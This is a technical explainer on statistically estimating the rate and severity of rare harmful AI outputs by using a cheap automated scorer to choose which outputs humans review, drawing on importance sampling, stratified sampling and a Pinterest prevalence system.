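# Estimating the tail of harmful AI outputs when a cheap scorer chooses what humans review

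## The problem: rare harms, a cheap score and a limited number of reviews

A deployed AI model can produce millions of outputs a day. Almost all are harmless, but a very small number do serious harm, for example by confirming a user's paranoid delusion or giving usable instructions for a weapon. Developers and outside auditors want to know how common such outputs are and how bad the worst of them get, but nobody can read every output. Operators can run an automated scorer on every output, typically a small classifier or a language model with a grading prompt. Each score is a guess at how harmful the output is. Trained people then review a few of the outputs, chosen partly by score.

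The task is to estimate the *tail* of a distribution, meaning its extreme upper end, using a cheap but unreliable score for every output and better but expensive human reviews of very few.

The *log* is the full set of scored outputs that someone wants to make a statement about. Each output has a *cheap score* X, which the scorer assigns, and a *severity* Y, which is how harmful the output is according to review. Higher is worse for both. The operator knows X for the whole log, but Y only for the reviewed outputs.

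*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations. A larger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It rated the potential for distorting beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of them. The study could cover so many conversations because a language model did the rating. Human experts cover far fewer, and for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed a little over 1,800 responses.

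### Three ways to describe the tail

The simplest description starts from a threshold u, the severity at which an output counts as harmful enough to matter. An output above it is an *exceedance*, and the *exceedance probability* is the share of such outputs in the log:

$$P = \Pr(Y > u)$$

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define the same quantity for language models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, with severities such as the length of a runaway response. They stress that the probability depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts. Here the prompts come from the log, so P can differ between months even if the model has not changed.

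One can also fix the share and ask for the severity. The severity exceeded once in a million outputs is the smallest level that no more than one output in a million lies above. Finance has the name value-at-risk for this kind of quantity, and hydrologists do the same thing when they speak of a hundred-year flood. One in a million is not an absurdly small share to care about. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that it will produce one harmful answer a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.)

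The third description is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR: the average severity among the worst given fraction of outputs. It too comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used it to choose portfolios and listed some of its other names, among them mean shortfall and tail VaR. If a is the fraction and q is the severity that a share a of outputs exceeds, then

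$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = q + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathrm{E}\big[\max(Y - q,\,0)\big]$$

An invented example shows how much these can differ from the average. Two models each have a log of ten million outputs. Severity runs from 0 to 100, and every output not in the table has severity 0.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of severity 10 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Outputs of severity 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
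| Average severity | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of outputs above severity 50 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Severity exceeded once in a million outputs | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 1,000 outputs | 10 | 19 |

The models have the same average severity, but most people would much rather deploy model A. Almost every safety benchmark for language models reports a mean, according to *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026).

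One weakness of the exceedance probability is that it treats a case just over the threshold exactly like one far beyond it, as Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) note in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*. If model B's thousand worst outputs had severity 60 instead of 100, the share above 50 would stay at 1 in 10,000, while CVaR would fall from 19 to 15. The choice of threshold can also reverse the ranking of the models. With u at 5 instead of 50, model A has more exceedances than model B (1% against 0.91%).

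When many outputs share the same rating, as they will on any crude severity scale, the formula above counts only as many of the outputs tied at q as fit into the worst thousandth. A common shorthand for CVaR instead averages everything at or above q. For model B, q is 10, so the shorthand averages all 91,000 outputs with nonzero severity and gives about 11 instead of 19. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out the theory for distributions with jumps of this sort.

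### Why random review fails

The obvious way to estimate P is to review m outputs chosen at random. If K of them are exceedances, the estimate is K/m. This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be far from P.

Each random review comes out as an exceedance with probability P, so a single review has variance P(1−P), and the average of m independent reviews has variance P(1−P)/m. Since the estimate is unbiased, that variance is also its mean squared error. An error of 0.001 is trivial if P is a half and ruinous if P is 0.00001, so the useful quantity is the error relative to P. Dividing by P² gives the relative mean squared error:

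$$\frac{P(1-P)/m}{P^2} = \frac{1-P}{Pm}$$

Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox give this formula for the failure of engineered systems in *Combining multiple surrogate models to accelerate failure probability estimation*. Suppose P is 1 in 100,000 and a typical error of 10% is acceptable. Then the relative mean squared error has to be 0.1², or 0.01, so m has to be about ten million reviews. At two minutes a review, one person would need more than 180 years of full-time work.

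When P is small, the formula is close to 1/(Pm), where Pm is the expected number of exceedances in the sample. The relative error therefore depends almost entirely on how many harms the reviewers find. It is 10% with 100 harms and 20% with 25. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, Liu (2019) says that getting the error down to 20% takes roughly 100 violating videos. This agrees with the formula if Liu's 20% is the half-width of a 95% interval, which is about twice the typical error. Liu adds that a uniform sample more often than not contains no examples of YouTube's rarer kinds of violation.

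With a realistic budget, a random sample will nearly always contain no harms. If reviewers read 1,800 random outputs, about as many responses as OpenAI's clinicians read, and P is again 1 in 100,000, the expected number of harms is 0.018, and about 98 samples in 100 contain none. Finding no harms in a sample of that size rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 600, which is more than 160 times the true rate. Random sampling is no better for estimating the other two quantities. The worst of 1,800 random outputs will typically be near the severity that one output in 1,800 exceeds, well below the severity that one in a million exceeds.

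Automated graders can replace people and greatly increase m, but m still limits how rare a behaviour they can measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model and having a language model grade the replies. The studies covered about 1.3 million conversations, yet OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. But a deployed model may handle billions of queries a day, as Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out.

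### Two shortcuts that fail

The scorer has already rated everything, so why not count what it flags? Suppose it flags a share r of the real harms and a share f of the harmless outputs. The share of the log with a flag is then

$$rP + f(1-P)$$

When harms are rare enough, the second term is much larger than the first. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for the language model that labels content at Pinterest. If one item in a thousand breaks the rules and the labeller wrongly flags one acceptable item in a thousand, about half of its positives are false. If P is 1 in 100,000 and the false alarm rate is the same, a scorer that catches 90% of real harms would produce a rate about 100 times the true one, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be real. This error is a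 bias, so it does not average out in a bigger log.

If we knew r and f exactly, we could solve for P. But if we have to estimate f, the error has to be much smaller than P itself. To get P within 10% in this example, we would need to know f to within about one in a million. Estimating f that precisely by randomly reviewing harmless outputs would take around a billion reviews, a hundred times as many as simple counting needs.

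Agreement between an automated rate and a later measurement isn't reassuring if the same grader produced both. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use the same graders before and after release, and they say these graders may be imperfect. A grader that flags too many outputs would inflate both rates, and the two would still agree.

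The other shortcut is to send reviewers only the highest-scored outputs. This is a sensible way to find and remove harms, but it leaves nearly the whole log unmeasured. Suppose reviewers read the top 2,000 outputs in a log of ten million and find 60 harms. The log contains at least 60 harms, but the total depends on the 9,998,000 outputs they didn't read. It is about 160 if 1 in 100,000 of those are harmful, and about 1,060 if 1 in 10,000 are. The reviews would look the same in both cases, because outputs below the cut had no chance of being reviewed.

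The harms that matter here are *misses*, which are harmful outputs that the scorer gives a low score. Sharma and colleagues checked for misses on a separate validation set. Their screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, so roughly a tenth never reached the model that rated severity. If the screen missed the same fraction of conversations with severe belief distortion, the true rate would be about 0.084% rather than 0.076%. The correction is small, but it depends on a miss rate that can't be estimated by reviewing only the top-scoring outputs.

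### Two methods from engineering and statistics

Structural engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the probability that a bridge or an aircraft part will fail under uncertain loads. An accurate simulation can show whether it fails under one particular load, but the simulation is slow and failures are rare. Engineers also use *surrogates*, which are fast, approximate models of the same structure. Peherstorfer and colleagues warn that counting failures in the surrogate alone, which is equivalent to the first shortcut, can give a badly biased answer. In *Multifidelity importance sampling*, Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues proposed using the surrogate only to find the region where failures are likely. The engineer then draws cases from that region more often than they would naturally occur, runs the accurate simulation on each, and gives each result a *weight* that corrects for the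 oversampling. For an AI log, the scorer corresponds to the surrogate and human review to the accurate simulation.

*Peaks over threshold* comes from the study of floods and other natural extremes, where records are often too short to include the events of interest. A town may have fifty years of river levels but need a wall that will hold back a flood expected once in five hundred years. The method sets a high threshold and fits a curve to the amounts by which observations exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, that curve should belong to the generalized Pareto family; Zhou cites Pickands (1975) and Davison and Smith (1990). An analyst can then extend the curve past the worst case on record. Applied to reviewed outputs, the method might estimate the severity that one output in a million exceeds, even if no output in the sample is that severe.

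The methods look complementary, since importance sampling could supply enough severe cases and the fitted curve could extend the estimate further into the tail. Whether they work for AI outputs depends mostly on how a biased scorer affects each one.

Some bias in a scorer is harmless. A scorer that rates every output at twice its real severity still puts them in the right order, and Chaudhuri and Willcox similarly note that a surrogate's systematic error is tolerable as long as its output rises and falls with the accurate model's. Misses, where the scorer gives a harmful output a low score, are more serious. Peherstorfer and colleagues show that the importance sampling estimate stays unbiased however bad the surrogate is, provided that every possible case keeps some chance of selection, but a poor surrogate can make the method need *more* evaluations of the accurate model than plain random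 sampling. A tail fit alone has no such guarantee, because its shape depends on the exceedances reviewers saw, and the scorer selected what they reviewed. Weights can in principle correct for that selection, but a miss that does reach a reviewer will carry a very large weight, and a few of those could determine the shape of the whole curve.

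## How importance sampling uses a cheap model

Suppose an engineer wants the probability P that a beam fails by bending too far. The uncertain inputs, such as the beam's length and the load on it, form a vector z, and the engineer knows their probability density p(z). A slow, accurate model determines whether the beam fails for a given z. I(z) is 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so P is the average of I(z) over inputs drawn from p. Plain random sampling estimates P by running the accurate model on inputs drawn from p and calculating the fraction that fail.

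The 2016 method of Peherstorfer and colleagues draws from a different density q, which puts more of the inputs near failures, and it uses a surrogate to find q. The 2017 paper by Peherstorfer and colleagues sets out the steps:

1. Draw n inputs from p and run the surrogate on each.
2. Keep the inputs for which the surrogate predicts failure.
3. Fit a density q to those inputs, for example a normal distribution.
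4. Draw m new inputs from q and run the accurate model on each.
5. Average the results, giving each failure the weight p(z)/q(z).

The estimate is therefore

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} I(z_i)\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}$$

If q produces inputs near some z a thousand times as often as p does, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. This final average does not use the surrogate. If the surrogate predicts no failures in step 2, the method sets q equal to p, which makes it plain random sampling.

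### Why the estimate is unbiased

Take a single term of the average, with its input drawn from q. Its expected value is

$$\int I(z)\,\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,q(z)\,dz = \int I(z)\,p(z)\,dz = P$$

The q cancels, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't depend on the surrogate's accuracy, so the estimate is right on average even if the surrogate's predictions are no better than chance. This remains true even though q depends on the random inputs from step 1, because the draws in step 4 are new and the equation holds for every q that step 3 could produce.

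The cancellation works only if q is positive wherever failures can occur, which is called the *support condition*. Peherstorfer and colleagues use a slightly stronger condition, that q is positive wherever p is. The stronger version is the one to use in practice, because an engineer can check it without knowing where the failures are. If q is zero on a region that holds a tenth of the failures, no draw lands there, and the estimate converges to 0.9P no matter how many runs the engineer does. A normal distribution is positive everywhere, so fitting one in step 3 meets the condition.

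### The ideal density

The best possible q would remove the variance altogether, which happens if every term in the average has the same value c. Then I(z)p(z)/q(z) = c for every draw, so q(z) = I(z)p(z)/c. A density has to integrate to 1, which forces c to equal P:

$$q^*(z) = \frac{I(z)\,p(z)}{P}$$

This is the natural distribution of inputs among failures. Every draw from it fails and has weight exactly P, so a single run of the accurate model would give the exact answer, as *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) proves. But computing the weight requires P, the number the engineer is trying to find, and drawing from q\* requires knowing which inputs fail, which can only be determined by running the accurate model.

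The surrogate's prediction can't simply replace I(z), as Cheng and Doostan (2025) explain in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. The resulting density would be zero wherever the surrogate predicts safety, so any failure that the surrogate misses would violate the support condition. Reviewing only the highest-scored AI outputs fails for the same reason. A smooth density fitted to the predicted failures also covers the region around them, so it can catch failures that the surrogate narrowly misses.

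### How a poor surrogate costs runs

The variance of the importance sampling estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\int I(z)\,\frac{p(z)^2}{q(z)}\,dz - P^2\right)$$

For plain random sampling, the integral equals P. Importance sampling therefore beats plain sampling exactly when the weight p/q, averaged over failures as they naturally occur, is below 1. Failures that q makes more likely lower this average, while failures that q makes less likely raise it, with no upper limit.

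A small invented example gives a sense of the sizes. Let z be a single standard normal input, and let the system fail when z exceeds 4, so that P is about 1 in 32,000. Let q be a normal distribution with the same spread as p but a different centre. The number of accurate runs needed for a typical error of 10% follows from the variance formula:

| Centre of q | Accurate runs needed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 370 million |
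| 0 (plain random sampling) | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 5,300 |
| 4 | 450 |
| 6 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 1.1 million |
| 9 | 92 million |

The method tolerates moderate errors in where q is centred. If the centre is two standard deviations too low or too high, q still cuts the number of runs by a factor of several hundred or more. However, a high failure rate among the draws is no evidence that q is good. When q is centred at 9, nearly every draw is a failure, yet q is almost 30 times worse than plain sampling. This is because most natural failures lie just above 4, where this q almost never draws, and a draw at 4 would carry a weight of about 90.

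The variance can be infinite. If p falls off like e^(−z) and q like e^(−3z), then q is positive everywhere and the estimate is unbiased, but the weights grow so fast in the tail that the integral above diverges. In *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs*, Alsup and Peherstorfer (2021) therefore warn against a q whose tails are much lighter than those of p.

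The 2017 paper by Peherstorfer and colleagues reports an experiment where a bad surrogate did this kind of damage. A beam of random length failed with probability of about 1 in 2,000. The researchers built one surrogate from 100 accurate simulations across the range of lengths and deliberately built another for a length of 1 only. The second surrogate led to a q with a sharp peak near that length, and the relative mean squared error stayed near 1 even after 100,000 accurate runs. Plain random sampling would have found about 50 failures in that many runs, for a relative mean squared error of 0.02.

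An estimator that always returned zero would have a relative mean squared error of 1. The estimate was still unbiased in theory, but presumably only because of very rare draws with enormous weights. An engineer who runs the procedure once will probably miss those draws and get an estimate that is too low.

### Effective sample size

Once the runs are done, the weights give a rough measure of how much information the sample holds. The *effective sample size* is

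$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where w is the weight of each case. If all m weights are equal, this comes to m. If 99 cases have weight 1 and one case has weight 99, it is about 4, since a single case supplies half of the total.

Alsup and Peherstorfer motivate the formula with an error bound for a version of the estimate that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by m. This version helps when p is known only up to a constant factor. Its mean squared error is at most a constant times (1 + χ²)/m, where χ² is the variance of the weights after scaling them to average 1. So m/(1 + χ²) acts as the sample size, and estimating χ² from the sample's weights gives the formula above.

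The cases to include in the sums depend on the question. Alsup and Peherstorfer want a q that they can reuse for many questions about p, so they include every draw. Someone who only wants P should include only the failures. The relative mean squared error is then about 1/m_eff − 1/m. In the example with q centred at 4, the 450 runs have an effective size of about 80 failures. Including all 450 draws would typically give an effective size of only a handful, because the few draws with the lowest z have nearly all the weight, even though the estimate of P is good.

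Another limitation is that the formula uses only the weights of sampled cases, so its result can look good even when the sample is missing a whole region of failures.

### What the method costs

If a surrogate run costs w₁ and an accurate run costs w, the total cost is

$$n\,w_1 + m\,w$$

since fitting q costs almost nothing by comparison. The first term is small only if the surrogate is cheap enough for n to be very large. Step 3 needs a decent number of predicted failures, and at a failure rate of 1 in 32,000, collecting 300 of them takes about 10 million surrogate runs. Peherstorfer, Willcox and colleagues (2017), in *Multifidelity importance sampling methods for rare event simulation*, say that direct sampling from the surrogate works well for probabilities above 1 in 100,000 but is insufficient for probabilities around one in a billion.

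Their remedy approaches the failure threshold in steps, using an older technique called the cross-entropy method. The engineer starts with an easier threshold that 1% to 10% of draws pass, and fits a density to the draws that pass it. Draws from that density tend to fall closer to the failure threshold, so the engineer can tighten the threshold and fit again, until reaching the real threshold. The engineer uses the surrogates for most of these steps, then starts the accurate model from the resulting density. In a heat-flow problem with a failure probability of about 6 in a billion, this cut the running time by almost a factor of 100. The researchers also used the method to estimate a one-in-a-million quantile for the fuel burn of a drone, where it was up to ten times faster.

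If an operator's scorer has already rated every output in the log, the first term adds no further cost, and the only remaining cost is m·w, for the reviews.

### How accurate a surrogate is worth building

A more accurate surrogate gives a better q, so the engineer needs fewer accurate runs, but the surrogate itself costs more. Alsup and Peherstorfer work out where to stop. They assume, among other things, that p has thin tails and that q is a normal distribution fitted around the peak of the surrogate's density. Their first theorem then bounds the loss from imperfect weights:

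$$1 + \chi^2 \le K_0\, e^{K_1 \delta}$$

Here δ measures the surrogate's error, and K₀ and K₁ are constants. As δ goes to zero, the bound approaches K₀, which depends on the kind of density fitted in step 3. Past a certain point a better surrogate makes little difference, because a normal distribution couldn't match the target exactly even if the surrogate were perfect.

The second theorem is about which combination of surrogate and accurate runs takes the least computing time. Suppose the surrogate solves its equations on a mesh of width h, with an error that shrinks like h^α and a computing time that grows like h^(−β). For a target mean squared error ε, setting h to ε^(1/(α+β)) makes the surrogate's computing time grow like ε^(−β/(α+β)), while the time for the accurate runs grows like 1/ε. Because β/(α+β) is below 1, accurate runs take up nearly all of the computing time at tight tolerances.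 A tighter tolerance justifies a better surrogate, but the surrogate can still be much cruder than one meant to replace the accurate model.

One test was a heat-flow problem with six unknowns, where the accurate model had 256 mesh elements and the surrogates had between 8 and 64. The estimated χ² was large for the coarsest surrogates but levelled off quickly as the number of elements increased. Across the two examples, the method reduced the error by more than a factor of ten compared with importance sampling that used only the accurate model and the same amount of computation.

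These rates don't apply to an AI scorer, which has no mesh width and no known formula linking its compute to its error. A developer would have to find the levelling-off point by experiment.

### Using several surrogates

Often an engineer has several surrogates and no way to tell which is best. The 2017 paper by Peherstorfer and colleagues fits a density to each of the k surrogates' predicted failures and draws from the equal mixture:

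$$q_{\text{mix}}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j(z)$$

The mixture is safe because it is at least 1/k times as large as each q_j everywhere, so no weight can be more than k times what it would be with the best surrogate alone. The integral in the variance formula is therefore also at most k times as large, and the variance is at most k times the best surrogate's variance plus (k − 1)P²/m.

The paper removes the extra term with *control variates*, which are quantities with a known average that one subtracts to cancel noise. Each density q_j integrates to 1, so the ratio q_j/q_mix averages exactly 1 over draws from the mixture. The estimator subtracts a multiple of each ratio and adds back that multiple's known average, which leaves the expected value unchanged. With the best multiples, the mean squared error is at most k times that of the best single surrogate. The proof covers only the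 best multiples, but in practice the engineer has to estimate them by least squares. This limitation hardly mattered in the experiments, because the mixture did about equally well with and without control variates.

For the beam, the mixture of the good and bad surrogates had about the same error as the good one alone. A second test followed a shock wave through a fluid, where the event of interest had a probability of about 1 in 850. The three surrogates differed in an ad hoc correction term that modellers usually choose by experience. One of them put q in almost the same place as p, so it gained nothing over plain sampling, but the mixture again performed about as well as the better surrogates.

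In *Multifidelity probability estimation via fusion of estimators*, Kramer, Marques and colleagues (2019) make a separate importance sampling estimate from each surrogate's density and then combine the estimates. The combined estimate is unbiased, and its mean squared error is no higher than that of any single estimate.

Both the 2016 and the 2017 papers report speedups of orders of magnitude over importance sampling that also uses the accurate model to build q. In the 2017 experiments, building q that way took 100,000 accurate runs before estimation began. The speedup comes from replacing those runs, and in the beam test it disappeared once m was so large that building q was a small part of the total runtime. Nobody would review 100,000 AI outputs just to decide which ones to review, so these speedups are little guide to how many reviews a scorer would save. The fair comparison for a scorer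 is with random review, and the gain depends on how well the scorer chooses the sample.

### Many inputs

The beam and shock tests had only one or two random inputs. Fitting a mixture of normal distributions gets rapidly harder as the number of inputs grows, and Cheng and Doostan add that the engineer also has to guess how many separate clusters of failures there are. Their Langevin method skips the fitting and builds q directly from the surrogate:

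$$q(z) \propto e^{-\ell \tanh h(z)}\,p(z)$$

The function h(z) is the surrogate's safety margin, which is negative when the surrogate predicts failure. The tanh squeezes the margin into the range from −1 to 1, so q is positive wherever p is, and the largest possible weight is at most e^(2ℓ) times the smallest. ℓ sets how much the method relies on the surrogate. When ℓ is zero, the method is plain random sampling. A larger ℓ concentrates the draws on predicted failures, but it also increases the error from each failure that the surrogate misses.

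The method draws from q using a random walk that drifts towards regions where q is high. The walk requires the surrogate's derivatives, which are easy to compute when the surrogate is a neural network or a simple formula. The method estimates the constant that makes q integrate to 1 by averaging over many surrogate runs, about a million in the tests.

The method worked very well on a standard eight-input test function for water flow through a borehole. The surrogate alone gave a failure probability that was off by 36%, and importance sampling reduced the typical error to 1%. With 1,000 inputs, the error fell from 64% to about 20%. On a heat-flow problem with 400 inputs and a neural network as the surrogate, it fell only from 85% to 65%, using fewer than 100 runs of the accurate model.

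In both large problems, the estimates had a bias of about 2%. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes draws from exactly q, but the random walk's draws only approximately follow q. Running the accurate model more times doesn't remove this bias, and in the 1,000-input problem the method clearly beat plain sampling only up to about 300 of those runs. The failure probabilities were mostly between 1% and 5%. At those rates, plain sampling needs at most about 10,000 runs for a 10% error, so the tests are weak evidence of how the method performs on events as rare as 1 in 100,000.

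Renganathan and Booth raise a different objection to the 2016 method and others like it. When the engineer has to train the surrogate on accurate runs, those runs don't count towards the final estimate. Their alternative uses every accurate run for both training and estimation, updating the surrogate and q after each batch. It also calculates the failure rate predicted by the surrogate from a large number of surrogate runs, then corrects it by using the accurate runs to estimate only the difference between that rate and the true one.

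Each batch comes from a mixture in which a share η of the draws follows the original density p:

$$q(z) = (1-\eta)\,\hat q(z) + \eta\,p(z)$$

Drawing a fraction η of the samples from p protects against a bad surrogate with little loss of efficiency. Since q is never below ηp, no weight can exceed 1/η. If a tenth of the draws come from p, the largest possible weight is 10, and the method needs at most about ten times as many runs as plain sampling, however wrong the surrogate is. Renganathan and Booth let η shrink slowly as evidence accumulates, so their limit on the weights rises over time.

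In one test with two inputs and four separate failure regions, the first five runs missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th run. For a failure probability of about 9 in 100,000, the estimate settled after around 200 accurate runs. But no test had more than five inputs.

A prompt to a language model has far more dimensions than any of these problems, and nobody can write down the density p for prompts. An operator with a fixed log of scored outputs doesn't need p, because they can set each output's chance of review based on its score.

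## Drawing the review sample from a log of scored outputs

The log is a fixed list of N outputs, and a fixed but unknown number of them are harmful. The only random step is choosing which outputs people review, and the operator controls that step completely.

### Chances of review and weights

The *inclusion probability* π of an output is its chance of being drawn into the review sample. The operator can set π based on the score, for example at 1 in 20 for high scores and 1 in 500 for low ones. Each reviewed output has a weight of 1/π, so a low-scoring one would represent 500 outputs.

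Let I be 1 for an output whose severity is above u, and 0 otherwise. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* adds up the weights of the harmful outputs in the sample S and divides by the size of the log:

$$\hat P_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{I_i}{\pi_i}$$

It is unbiased for the same reason as importance sampling, provided that no output has a zero chance of review.

The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator* suits a slightly different procedure. The operator makes m separate draws, each of which picks output i with probability p_i, and the same output can come up twice:

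$$\hat P_{HH} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \frac{I_{i_t}}{N\,p_{i_t}}$$

This is the importance sampling estimate from the previous section, with 1/N as the natural density for every output and p_i in place of q. When the sample is a small part of the log, repeats are rare and π_i is close to m·p_i, so the two estimators give nearly the same result.

The simplest way to draw a sample with unequal chances is to flip a biased coin for each output, but this makes the number of reviews random. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, study a design that keeps the same inclusion probabilities and always selects the planned number of outputs. They prove that in large samples this design never has higher variance than coin flips. The reduction in variance depends on how strongly the estimate varies with the number of reviews. For rare harms that relationship is weak,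 and in the worked example below a fixed number would lower the variance by less than 1%, so the main benefit is a predictable budget.

How should the chance of review depend on the score? Let h(x) be the share of harmful outputs among those with score x. With coin flips, the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)$$

For a given expected number of reviews, this is smallest on average when π is proportional to the square root of h. Zrnic and Candès (2024) derive a more general version of this rule in *Active Statistical Inference*. An output whose score implies 100 times the harm rate of another should have only 10 times the chance of review. If the score identified harms with certainty, h would be 0 or 1 and the rule would reduce to the ideal density from the previous section. Real scores leave some doubt, and the square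 root keeps the weights of low-scored harms from growing too large.

### Sampling in bands

An operator can get most of this benefit by splitting the log into a few bands by score and reviewing a random sample from each. Suppose band b has N_b outputs, and reviewers find K_b harms in n_b reviews. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate becomes

$$\hat P = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\cdot\frac{K_b}{n_b}$$

Each reviewed output in band b has weight N_b/n_b. If P_b is the band's true harm rate, the variance is, to a very close approximation,

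$$\sum_b \left(\frac{N_b}{N}\right)^2 P_b(1-P_b)\left(\frac{1}{n_b} - \frac{1}{N_b}\right)$$

For a fixed total of m reviews, the *Neyman allocation* makes this as small as possible. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Each band gets reviews in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes:

$$n_b = m\,\frac{N_b\sqrt{P_b(1-P_b)}}{\sum_k N_k\sqrt{P_k(1-P_k)}}$$

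In an invented log of 1,000,000 outputs, 10,000 score high, and 5% of these are harmful. Another 90,000 have middling scores, with a harm rate of 0.2%. The remaining 900,000 score low, with a harm rate of 0.01%. The three bands contain 500, 180 and 90 harmful outputs, 770 in total. The table compares ways to allocate 3,000 reviews. The relative standard error is an estimate's typical error divided by the true value.

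| Split of the 3,000 reviews | High | Middle | Low | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random across the log | about 30 | about 270 | about 2,700 | 66% |
| In proportion to band size | 30 | 270 | 2,700 | 65% |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 41% |
| Neyman | 430 | 794 | 1,776 | 36% |

The Neyman split gives an estimate as accurate as one from about 10,000 random reviews. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 35,000 reviews with this split, compared with about 115,000 random ones. The scorer saves around two thirds of the reviews, which is useful but far short of the gains in the engineering examples.

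With 1,000 reviews per band, the low band accounts for about 80% of the variance, even though it holds only 90 of the 770 harms. Each review there stands for 900 outputs. Reviewers would find a harm in only about one in ten samples of 1,000 from that band, and when they did, it would add 900 to the estimate, more than the true total of 770. In the high band they would find about 50 harms, each adding only 10 to the estimate.

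The Neyman split reduces the weight of each low-band review to about 507, but the low band still accounts for about 60% of the variance. The reviews from that band will usually contain no harmful outputs. If a better scorer had put the low band's 90 harmful outputs in the high band, and the operator knew that none remained in the low band, 3,000 reviews would give an error of about 15%.

These errors apply to estimates for the log itself. To estimate the model's underlying harm rate on similar traffic, the operator must also allow for chance variation in the number of harms in the log, as *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) does for its own estimator. With 770 harms, this variation is about 3.6%, which hardly matters next to the 36% error.

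### Splitting the reviews on guessed rates

The Neyman rule requires each band's harm rate, which the operator doesn't know but could take from the scorer's predictions. Moderate mistakes in these rates have a limited effect because the rule uses a square root. If the operator in the example guesses a low-band rate ten times too low, the estimate's error rises from 36% to 42%. A guess 100 times too low raises it to 62%, almost as bad as random review. If the guess is zero, nobody reviews the low band and the estimate is biased.

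In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested splits based on guessed rates on 19 question-answering systems. For each test, they sorted a pool of 1,000 answers into ten bands by automatic score and divided 250 human labels among the bands, either by guessed rates or in proportion to band size. Each label recorded whether the cited evidence supported the answer. Splitting by guessed rates gave a lower mean squared error than the proportional split for 13 of the 19 systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

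The largest increase came from overconfident scores. In that system's top band the scores were close to 1, which implied that nearly all the answers had support, so the rule cut the band's labels from 25 to 5. Only 77% of those answers had support, so the band needed far more than 5 labels. Artificially making the scores more confident increased the error in 26 of 27 tests across all the datasets, while making them less confident reduced it in 20.

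Liu and colleagues recommend starting with bands and a proportional split. This is sensible for their outcomes, which are common, but in the three-band example it barely improves on random review. A proportional split removes only the variation between bands, and when harms are rare, almost all the variation is within bands. An operator measuring rare harms therefore has to use an uneven split and accept some risk from wrong guesses.

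A pilot could replace the guesses. In the same study, splits that combined pilot results with the scores beat splits based on scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems. However, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate can also bias it. A pilot also reveals little about rare harms. An operator who reviews 300 outputs from the low band in the example has only about a 3% chance of finding even one harm.

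Using more bands doesn't always reduce the error. In one of the study's datasets, with 100 labels and 40 bands, 30 of the bands got only two labels each. Halving the number of bands lowered the error.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

The closest working system is at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. Dobi and colleagues measure the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. An item with a thousand views counts a thousand times:

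$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j V_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

where C is the number of views and V is 1 if the item breaks the policy. Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score s. The probability of drawing an item is proportional to

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \varepsilon)$$

The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk scores affect the sample. The small constant ε keeps items with a score of zero eligible for selection, and items without a score get a stand-in value such as the day's median.

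A program can draw the sample in one pass through the day's items. It picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(U)/w, and keeps the m items with the smallest results.

The estimate is a Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of the violating views divided by a Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of all views. In production both exponents are 1, so the number of views cancels:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i V_i/(s_i+\varepsilon)}{\sum_i 1/(s_i+\varepsilon)}$$

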